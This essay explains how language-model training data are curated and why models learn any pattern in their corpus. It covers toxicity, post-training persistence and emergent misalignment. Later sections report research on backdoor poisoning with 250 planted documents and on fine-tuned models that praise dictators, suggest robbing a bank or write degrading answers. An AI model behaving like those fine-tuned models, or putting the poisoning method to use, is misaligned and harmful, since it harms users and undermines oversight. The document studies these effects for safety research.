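# Why Training Data Curation Matters for Language Models, and How Curating Differs from Censoring

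## How training data are gathered and selected

A language model is a computer program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given passage. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have had further training. To build a language model, developers collect a very large body of text, called the corpus, and adjust the model until its estimates fit that text well. They do not write vocabulary, facts or manners into the model by hand, so the contents of the corpus largely determine how it will write. Curation is deciding what a corpus contains and in what proportions.

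### Predicting the next token

Models process text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove." The model receives everything up to the last word and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, perhaps a high one for "stove" and "table" and a tiny one for "parliament". Because the next word in the text is "stove", an automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "stove" more probable after those words. Training repeats this step for trillions of tokens. To produce text, a computer runs the finished model on some opening words, draws one of the probable tokens, appends it and runs the model again.

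In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) adopt the common view that language models are fundamentally "a method for modeling statistical patterns in data". These patterns include grammar, the regularity that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", and the tone in which members of a given forum answer newcomers.

### From text predictor to assistant

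Training runs in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published its data as well as the models. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them from web pages. During this stage the model learns grammar, most of its knowledge and its range of styles.

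Midtraining uses the same kind of prediction as pretraining, but it is shorter and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen corpus. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but the corpus typically mixes general text with code, mathematics and examples of instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits the stage with gains in mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of its pretraining total. More than half of those 100 billion tokens were synthetic text, much of it written or rewritten by other models.

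At this point, the model is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on a quiz sheet. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The Olmo team first trained on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. During post-training, the model learns to reply, follow instructions and decline some requests.

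The choice of pretraining text matters partly because post-training may not repair the problems it causes. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns a model learns in pretraining are hard to remove, and that later training only redirects or suppresses them. Their experiments used a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, but this concern is a common reason for attending to the corpus early.

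### One page through the pipeline

A forum thread about bicycle repair, whose members are knowledgeable but swear a lot, enters a corpus through a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that, according to Albalak and colleagues, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by three to five billion a month. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 104 crawls up to the end of 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents, many of them the same page saved on different visits.

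A program first extracts the text from the page and discards the layout code. A filter then removes documents whose web addresses are on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. The bicycle forum is not on the list. Simple rules then remove documents that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves, or include stock spam phrases. (C4, an older corpus, also excluded every page containing a word from a fixed list, which would have removed the thread.) A language identifier removes text that is not in English. After these steps and some sentence-level rules, 38.8 billion documents remain.

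Removing exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents, then brought the count to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers, and keeping only the most recent version from each group brought it to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long passages that recur across the collection and left 9.7 billion documents.

A classifier is a program that gives each document a score or a category. One classifier sorted the Olmo documents into 24 topics, including politics and adult content, and another scored their quality by how closely they resembled question-and-answer text.

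To set the proportions, the team trained many very small models on different blends of topics, measured how well each did on a range of tests, and used the results to calculate which blend should do best. That blend contained much more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within each topic, the team then used quality scores to decide how often each document would appear. In the example the team gives, the lowest-scoring 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. Making a kind of text more frequent in this way is called upsampling. The bicycle thread might end up in either group, depending on how much its members explain as well as swear.

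The final mixture contained about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one for every eighty at the start. Curation is less severe than this ratio suggests, because a large part of the discarded text was copies, spam and text in other languages, and removing it involved no judgement about swearing or opinion. Judgements about content come mostly at the end, in the classifiers and the blend.

An earlier corpus from the same institute shows how much a single filter setting can matter. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, cut about 200 terabytes of raw text down to 11. They also filtered for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. They trained two classifiers on a public set of labelled comments, one for hate and one for sexual or "not safe for work" text, and removed single sentences rather than whole pages. The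 bicycle thread would probably have lost its worst lines and kept its advice. Of the two cut-off scores they tried, the lenient one removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text and the strict one removed 29.1 to 34.9%.

Models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better on the tests. The team still chose the lenient cut-off, which left more abuse in Dolma, because the strict one, combined with the other filters, would have left too little text to reach the planned size. Soldaini and colleagues also write that toxicity has no single definition and that the "quality" filters in general use select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

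### Six things a curator can do

Curators can do more with a text than keep or delete it, though people who argue about training data often speak as if those were the only options. The bicycle thread can illustrate the others.

| Operation | What happens to the page full of swearing |
|---|---|
| Include | The page enters the corpus once, as it stands. |
| Remove | The page, or every sentence in it that contains an oath, stays out. |
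| Reweight | The page stays in, but pages of its kind make up a smaller (or larger) share of the corpus than they do of the web. |
| Rewrite | A language model retells the repair advice without the oaths, and the new version takes the page's place. |
| Label | The page stays word for word, with a marker that flags strong language. |
| Write new text | The curator adds a dialogue in which an angry customer swears at a mechanic and the mechanic answers calmly. |

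Filtering refers only to removal. Albalak and colleagues give a formal account of the first three rows, in which a selection method assigns each text a whole number, the number of times it will appear in the corpus. Zero means removal, one means plain inclusion, and anything higher means upsampling. The method uses one function to score the text for usefulness and a rule to convert the score into a count. In a filter, that rule is a threshold. Rewriting and labelling change the text and can leave its count unchanged. New text was never on the web, so no choice of counts could have produced it.

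Maini and colleagues combined four of these operations in one project. They scored web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 and had a language model rewrite the milder problem cases in an explanatory style. For example, an archive page for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture and the parent explains what lynching was. The rewrite keeps the subject in the corpus but drops the archive's wording, which is a loss if one wants a model that can write like an archivist. They used the worst material to generate dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into short educational pieces. They also tested plain removal, and tried scattering a special marker through unsafe passages so that the model would learn to associate the marker with such content.

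### Selection in a 2026 model

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much selection goes into a current large model. It describes a model with 501 billion parameters, built mainly for coding and reasoning. The company's engineers started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. Excluding non-English pages, which were processed separately, these held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies cut that to 52.7 trillion, filtering with rules cut it to 19.5 trillion, and filtering with classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion. General English text shrank the most, to about a fifteenth of its starting volume, while mathematics, which was not filtered with classifiers, kept about a third.

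That difference was deliberate. Reflection found that the rules developers commonly apply early in a pipeline discard a lot of good technical writing. When its engineers ran those rules over the technical web text they had finally kept, the rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each field, about 1.8 trillion in all. The rules are crude tests of whether a page resembles ordinary prose, and pages of formulas or code often do not, though nobody designed the rules to suppress mathematics. A filter can thus remove far more than its designers intended, and they may not notice until somebody checks what it removed.

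The final pretraining blend was 35% code, 35% English web text, 24% science and engineering, and 5% web text in other languages, with a small remainder. These proportions are very different from the web's. The best English pages appeared about twice. Reflection also filtered out sexual and similar content and removed sensitive personal information.

Training data can be heavily selected even when a developer adds few filters of its own. *OPEN-1B* (2026) deliberately keeps its recipe light, taking existing public collections, about 450 billion tokens, and adding only three filters. But other people's rules and classifiers had already filtered those collections, and one of the three added filters, a minimum score for educational value, discards about three quarters of the collection it applies to.

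Using the raw crawl would not avoid selection either. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but the general English pages alone held over 100 trillion before near-duplicates were removed, so the engineers had to leave out most of the text, whatever they thought of it. Drawing pages at random would also have been a choice, one that favoured the web's own proportions, including its share of spam. The crawl itself also reflects earlier choices. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) identifies which addresses a crawler visits, which languages it covers and how often it returns as decisions that shape whether a corpus contains hate speech, pornography or political rhetoric.

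Developers always select training data in some way, so the practical question is which data they select and by what standard. Their choices matter to people outside the laboratories. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics.

The usual defence of curation rests on two claims. The first is that a language model will learn any pattern in its corpus that helps it predict text, whether or not anyone wants it to. The second is that choosing text with this in mind is not censorship. Even developers who believe the second claim use the word "censorship" inconsistently. Maini and colleagues write, "Safety is not about censorship", but in the discussion section of the same paper they describe removing all unsafe examples as "merely censoring data".

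## Why a language model learns any pattern in its data

A language model learns any pattern, wanted or not, that helps it predict text. This is largely because training reduces the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicted each next token in the corpus. The loss depends only on the text and the model's probabilities.

### The training loss

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. A probability of 100% gives a loss of zero, 50% gives 0.69, 1% gives 4.61, and the loss grows without limit as the probability nears zero. The training loss is the average of these values over the training text. This is the standard definition, and it is the one used in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues,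 2026).

Take a single context, such as the words "This printer is". Suppose that in the corpus a token w follows it with frequency p(w), and that the model gives that token the probability q(w). The average loss in this context is

L = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p(w) ln p(w) splits it into two parts:

L = −Σ p(w) ln p(w) + Σ p(w) ln( p(w) / q(w) )

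The first term is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token would be even to someone who knew all the frequencies. It contains only p, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the corpus. It is never negative, because ln x never exceeds x − 1, and it is zero only when q(w) equals p(w) for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus.

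*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) attributes the entropy to the many choices a human writer has at each word, and calls the divergence "excess entropy". Since no model's loss can fall below the entropy, a model improves in pretraining only by reducing the excess.

Neither part measures whether a token is false, cruel or unfit to print. In ordinary pretraining, a developer can discourage a certain continuation only by changing the corpus, which changes p. Post-training can add a different objective later.

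The model also learns to match one particular corpus. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) assumes that with unlimited data, size and computing power, a model would reproduce its training distribution exactly. On a different collection, even that ideal model's loss would exceed the collection's entropy by the divergence between the two collections. The paper's example uses two sets of photographs, but the algebra is the same for text.

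### Sixty rude sentences in a thousand

Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 sentences beginning "This printer is", and that the next word is a swear word in 60 of them. If we simplify the choice to two outcomes, a swear word or anything else, a model that gives swearing a 6% probability has an average loss of 0.06 × 2.813 + 0.94 × 0.062, or about 0.227 nats, all of which is entropy. The table compares this model with others that give swearing a lower or higher probability.

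| Probability the model gives to swearing | Loss (nats) | Part due to divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.415 | 0.188 |
| 1% | 0.286 | 0.059 |
| 6% | 0.227 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.306 | 0.079 |

The training procedure works sentence by sentence, without using this table. Each sentence moves the model's score for swearing up or down in proportion to how far the prediction was off. For the polite model at 1%, each of the 60 rude sentences pushes the score up by 0.99 units and each of the 940 clean ones pushes it down by 0.01. The total is 59.4 up and 9.4 down, so the model becomes ruder. At 6%, the total is 56.4 in each direction, so the model stays at 6%. A model that starts at 20% moves down to 6% by the same process.

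Every number would be the same if the 60 sentences had continued with "jammed", a common misspelling, a correct fact about toner, or a slur instead of a swear word.

Real text usually gives a model more than three words of context. Suppose 500 of the sentences come from office email, where 5 continue with a swear word, and 500 come from forum posts, where 55 do. A model that gives swearing a 6% probability everywhere overestimates it in email and underestimates it in forum posts. A model that gives it 1% in email and 11% in forum posts has a loss of 0.056 on the email and 0.347 on the posts. Its average loss is 0.201, which is lower than the 0.227 that was the best possible for a model that ignored the setting.

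A model can lower its loss by picking up the signs that distinguish an office email from a forum rant, such as "Dear all", a job title under a signature, or a username. It learns when people swear as well as how often. Without any programmed rule about manners, the trained model will seldom continue the opening of an office email with a swear word, but will fairly often do so for a forum rant.

### How far "any" holds

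An ideal model would learn every regularity that lowers its loss. A real model has limited parameters and sees limited text, so it learns the ones that are frequent enough for a model of its size and training to find.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula in which one part of the loss shrinks as the model gains parameters and another shrinks as it gets more training text. When one part is much larger than the other, reducing the smaller one barely lowers the total loss. The loss also includes the entropy of the text, which neither more parameters nor more training text can reduce.

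A model needs more text to learn weak patterns than strong ones. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that a model can use a link between two tokens only if the link is distinguishable from chance in the training text, and chance variation shrinks with the square root of the amount of text. A link half as strong therefore takes about four times as much text to detect. Links usually weaken with distance, so models learn to use nearby words before distant ones. If the only sign that a text comes from a forum appears several hundred tokens before the mention of the printer, a briefly trained model may miss it.

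Cagnetta and colleagues calculated how fast the loss should fall as training text increases, using this property and how much each further token of context helps predict the next token. Their calculation matched the results of models trained from scratch on two collections, one of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles.

A model can fail to learn facts that make up too small a share of its training data, even when it sees them many times. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts, even after about 3,000 passes over each biography. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with a larger set of biographies, also recalled nearly nothing when biographies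 made up 30% or less of the mixture, but it recalled about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%.

One study suggests that small models don't learn rare facts because using their limited capacity for more common patterns lowers the loss more. A person's birthplace helps predict sentences about that person, while slightly better grammar helps nearly everywhere, so a birthplace that appears too rarely in the data is not worth the space. Larger models can learn rarer facts. In the study's measurements, doubling a model's size cut the frequency a fact needed by slightly more than half.

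Removing some of the data can increase how much a model learns. When Gu and colleagues dropped half of the biographies at random and gave the rest the same total share of the mixture, a model that had learned almost nothing recalled 37% of the facts. Each remaining biography appeared twice as often, which raised it above the threshold for being learned.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of repetition in *Hubble*. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a corpus, each a set number of times between 0 and 256, and trained models of one billion and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The same number of repeats led to weaker memorisation in the larger corpus, and the larger models memorised text after fewer repeats than the smaller ones. Memorisation of text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by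 the end, while text confined to the last quarter was memorised more strongly than text spread evenly throughout.

These limits do little to stop a model from learning ordinary bad language. Swearing at printers is frequent, simple and spread over many documents, and a model can predict it from nearby words alone. The thresholds matter more for an obscure slur, a single person's address or a fringe theory, but they fall as models get bigger.

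### Evidence from toxic text

The best-known early measurement of toxic output from language models is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and gave the first half to five models of the time, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each first half, up to 20 tokens long. An automatic scorer, the Perspective API, estimated how likely people were to find each continuation toxic. The researchers counted how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5.

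For toxic beginnings, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was between 82% and 90%, depending on the model. For harmless beginnings it was still between 44% and 60%. This is a lenient test, and the figures are a poor guide to how often a user would have met toxic text, but no one had instructed these models to be rude. Gehman and colleagues also scored GPT-2's training text and found that 4.3% of its documents were toxic, although the developers had excluded a list of offensive forums. In an open imitation of the same collection, 2.1% of documents were toxic.

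The gap between toxic and harmless beginnings is what we would expect from the split between email and forum. One of the five models, CTRL, shows this more neatly because it accepts a marker naming the kind of text wanted. With only the Wikipedia marker, it produced clearly less toxic text than with only the marker for general web pages. When it was also given half a sentence to continue, the choice of marker made little difference.

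Language models do not match human habits exactly. *GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of a later Google model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt, and describes large models as sometimes too strongly influenced by their prompts. In the human-written sentences that Gehman and colleagues collected, those that were more toxic in one half were, if anything, slightly less toxic in the other. This is partly because of how they sampled the sentences, so the comparison is rough.

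Researchers can test whether toxic text causes toxic output by changing the corpus and training again. Comparing existing models cannot establish the cause, since they differ in many other ways. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models on filtered text and concluded that toxic training data directly affects a model's rate of toxicity. But filtering also shrinks the corpus, which might change a model regardless of what was removed.

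Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used a corpus of about 100 million words of speech to children, subtitles, books and similar material, in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. A check of 200 flagged sentences found that the great majority contained slurs or highly aggressive wording, despite the intended audience. The researchers trained one model on the full corpus, one without the toxic sentences, and, as a control, one without an equal number of harmless sentences. They measured bias as how often a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a version that contradicted the stereotype.

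Dropping the toxic sentences lowered bias considerably and slightly reduced the model's scores on grammar and basic world knowledge. Dropping harmless sentences instead reduced those scores by about as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the model had been learning stereotypes from the toxic sentences.

In another version of the corpus, a large language model reworded the toxic sentences but kept their meaning. Bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced biases of its own. A stereotype may also survive in the meaning of a sentence after the insult is removed.

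These models were very small and filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. The group proposes using such models for a first test because they take under 30 hours of processor time, against more than 500 for a standard model. The group also compared existing models. Those with better language scores tended to be more biased, both among 16 standard models (correlation 0.75) and among nine small ones (0.83). Getting better at language and picking up stereotypes seem to go together, as one would expect if both lower the same loss.

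### How few documents can be enough

People can also plant text in a corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested how many planted documents it takes to install a behaviour. They deliberately chose a harmless one, in which the model produces nonsense after a certain phrase and writes normally otherwise.

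Researchers trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to teach a particular behaviour. Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 documents, but not from 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

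Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. The loss may explain why a fixed number of documents could be enough. The trigger phrase occurs only in the poisoned documents, where nonsense always follows it. The billions of clean documents contain no examples of the phrase followed by anything else, so they don't counter the pattern as the 940 polite sentences did in the printer example.

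This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger corpus dilutes what a model memorises. Their models had to store many separate passages and biographies, while the planted documents all taught one simple rule. That difference may explain the different results, but this is a guess.

In a related experiment, the planted behaviour was to switch from English to German when the phrase appeared. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour, but Souly and colleagues could not say what determined how fast it faded.

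Among the 9.7 billion web documents that the Olmo team had after removing copies, 250 would be about one in 39 million, and no filter is thorough enough to catch them all. The result applies to behaviour tied to a cue that hardly anything else in the corpus contains. It does not mean that 250 rude pages make a model rude, because the corpus also contains a great deal of polite text in the same contexts.

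### Does post-training make this irrelevant?

The unwanted patterns a base model learns may not matter in everyday use, because hardly anyone uses a base model. People use assistants, which have been through post-training and rarely show these patterns. But the patterns matter more if Maini and colleagues are right that post-training only redirects or suppresses them, since further training or an unusual prompt may then bring them back.

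In an early attempt at correction, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23% for harmless prompts and from 88% to 59% for toxic ones. This was among the most effective methods they tested, but it was still easy to get toxic text from the model. They wondered whether a model could ever fully "forget" toxic text it had already learned from.

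*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why such habits persist. It treats training as compression, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. The theory covers a model that is trained on a huge pretraining corpus and a small alignment set, which teaches it to act as people intend, and then trained a little further on something else. Under the paper's assumptions, this further training worsens the model's fit to each body of text in inverse proportion to its size. If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set worsens roughly a thousand times as much. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same pull, and calls the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

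One experiment tested whether a model returns to an earlier stage of training more easily than it moves to a later one. The researchers trained three base models on example answers, saved each at three stages, and collected answers from every stage. Then they trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. In one typical case the losses were 0.159 and 0.202, but in another they were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

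Another experiment trained two base models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, followed by between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. A parallel version used positive and negative film reviews. The models trained on the most safe examples did best at first, but their performance fell fastest after a small number of unsafe examples, before the decline levelled off. They ended up worse than models trained on fewer safe examples. The drop was steeper in larger models, up to seven billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

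Ji and colleagues interpret the steep drop as a return to pretrained behaviour and the levelling off as a sign that the model had nearly completed that return. This fits the results, but the later training used examples of that same behaviour, so the experiment shows that the old behaviour is easy to restore, not that it returns on its own. The theory also assumes that text is distributed in a particular way, and the group did not follow a model through all of pretraining and alignment because of the cost. A later paper, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), extends the idea to single training examples, arguing that those most likely to trigger a return are the ones that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

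More direct evidence comes from giving different base models the same post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the corpora contained about AI systems. They then post-trained every model on the same data, about four billion tokens of example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The test questions put an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one.

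After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the unaltered corpus chose the harmful action 34% of the time. A model whose corpus had included about 1% extra text showing AI systems behaving well chose it 9% of the time. The difference had lasted through post-training, which no one had tried to undo in either model.

Another of their models was trained on extra text about AI systems behaving badly. As expected, it was somewhat worse than the unaltered model before post-training, at 51% against 45%, but it was better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may have a clearer target when a model has learned a bad behaviour thoroughly.

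## How one learned pattern changes other behaviour

A language model can lower its loss by recognising who is writing as well as where. Within a single forum, some people swear, insult newcomers and give careless advice, while others do none of these things. Because such habits occur together in text, training a model on one of them can bring out others that the training examples don't contain.

### Inferring the speaker

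*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values, style and other characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays the same. A model that can infer the persona can predict the rest of the text more easily.

Suppose 5% of the people on a forum are abrasive. They swear in 40% of their posts and insult the reader in 30%. Everyone else swears in 2% of posts and insults the reader in 1%, and within each group the two habits are unrelated. Before a model has seen any of a person's posts, its best estimate of the probability that their next post insults the reader is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 2.5%.

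Then the poster swears, without insulting anyone. By Bayes' rule, this raises the probability that the poster is one of the abrasive people from 5% to 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.019), or about 51%, and the estimated probability of an insult in the next post rises to about 16%.

A prompt can shift a model's estimate of the speaker in this way for one conversation. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, changes the model's parameters, so it can shift the estimate in every conversation.

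### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment with human values and coherence. A coherent answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment.

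The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In a control where the requests presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain the effect.

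Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o then wrote correct answers, answers with obvious errors and answers with subtle errors. Training on any set of wrong answers made a model broadly misaligned, and the subtle errors did slightly more damage than the obvious ones. Training on the correct answers did not have this effect. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives the example of a user who needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original model suggests freelance work first, while the model trained on wrong car advice starts with robbing a bank.

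Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. This suggests that fine-tuning does not cause misalignment merely by weakening refusal training. They also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers without giving the model any to copy.

Later experiments found higher rates in some models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Turner and others in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers and measured rates between 17% and 35%. The same models trained on good answers in those fields stayed below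 0.5%.

The effect is also easy to weaken. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on risky or bad advice with ordinary chat mixed in. One gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, and the other five hardly ever did. When Nadaf repeated the original comparison in a 14-billion-parameter model, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the security-course version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. This reverses Betley and colleagues' result, but the judge's scores are imprecise at such low rates.

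### The persona explanation

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest account of how most researchers first explain why learning one pattern changes other behaviour. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many speakers, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Post-training then makes it usually speak as one character, the helpful assistant. When further training rewards a strange answer, the model shifts towards the kind of character who would give that answer. For example, someone who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so a model trained to do this becomes more likely to produce other things malicious people write.

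This explains why the security course made a difference, since writing faulty code for a teacher who asked for it is evidence of following instructions. It also explains a result that Marks and colleagues cite, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names later said that the United States has 38 states. The bird names don't imply that number, but a nineteenth-century writer would use both.

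Wang and colleagues found further evidence in the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler components called features, to look for features that became more active after training on bad answers. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

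Some reasoning models trained on bad answers also referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. The change was quick to reverse. OpenAI reports that the model trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers after further training on 120 examples of secure code.

Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful training. The model read identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, so any difference in the activations came from the description. Blocking that difference throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. But the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so the intervention may have prevented learning more generally. About 82% of the persona pattern lay outside a similar pattern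 for formal and casual style, so by this measure persona and style are distinct in the model but overlap.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. For each test question, they measured how far the original model's activations lay from its average activations on the training prompts. Questions further from that average tended to get less evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that the training spreads bad behaviour to similar prompts, and that talk of a general evil persona is misleading.

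They also found that converting training examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, lowered the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. The internal change behind misalignment differed between training sets. Removing the direction associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

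These results are hard to reconcile with the idea of one evil character who takes over everywhere. They count less strongly against a weaker claim, that training makes certain kinds of speaker more likely in contexts resembling the training data. Wang and colleagues had themselves found several persona features, and different sets of bad advice led to different kinds of misconduct. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions will get bad answers afterwards, which is consistent with either view. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

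### Training a model to swear

Unlike insecure code and bad medical advice, swearing is usually not harmful in itself, so it is a better test of whether changing only how a model speaks can change how it behaves. The most direct evidence comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*.

The researcher asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to "tell me about" topics taken from the titles of Wikipedia articles. Another model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing, with instructions to keep the facts and advice. Two models then checked each rewritten answer and rejected any that had become hostile to the reader, added speculation or insulted a culture or ethnic group. The researcher read 30 of the approximately 2,000 answers that passed both checks and found them satisfactory. The researcher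 then fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the profane answers and another on plain ones, and asked both copies the questions from the insecure-code study.

The automatic judge was unreliable. In a trial run of 200 answers, it gave low marks to replies whose only fault was crude language. A crude but friendly description of the Svalbard seed vault, written for a bored user, scored 10 out of 100. The researcher switched to a different judge and instructed it to accept swearing as long as the message was harmless. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. One reply scored zero although it contained only a rude question about what was wrong and an offer to help the bored user.

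The researcher read the 75 answers with the worst scores and considered 10 clearly malicious and another two selfish but not malicious. The comparison model had produced no malicious answers. The 10 in 75 figure covers only the answers the judge had scored worst, so it is not a misalignment rate.

The fine-tuned model had lost much of the assistant's politeness, even on questions unlike anything in its training data. Its answers were gruff, less coherent and sometimes selfish. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed policies such as a global minimum wage and extreme redistribution of wealth, which the researcher compared to the sincere views of people on the far left. A few answers were nasty. One asked for help tracking down a woman who had left the speaker and described her in degrading sexual terms. Even the harmful answers sounded more like an unpleasant person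 than the cartoon villain of the insecure-code experiments. The researcher concluded that all the answers were consistent with "the type of person who swears a lot".

This is one forum study of one small model. The researcher did most of the grading, and relatives checked ten of the ratings. The researcher's checks also found many answers in which the rewriting had changed more than vocabulary. The study did not test a simpler explanation. Once the model has produced a swear word, ordinary prediction makes rude text more likely to follow, so the rudeness might come from the swearing already in the answer, with no lasting change in persona.

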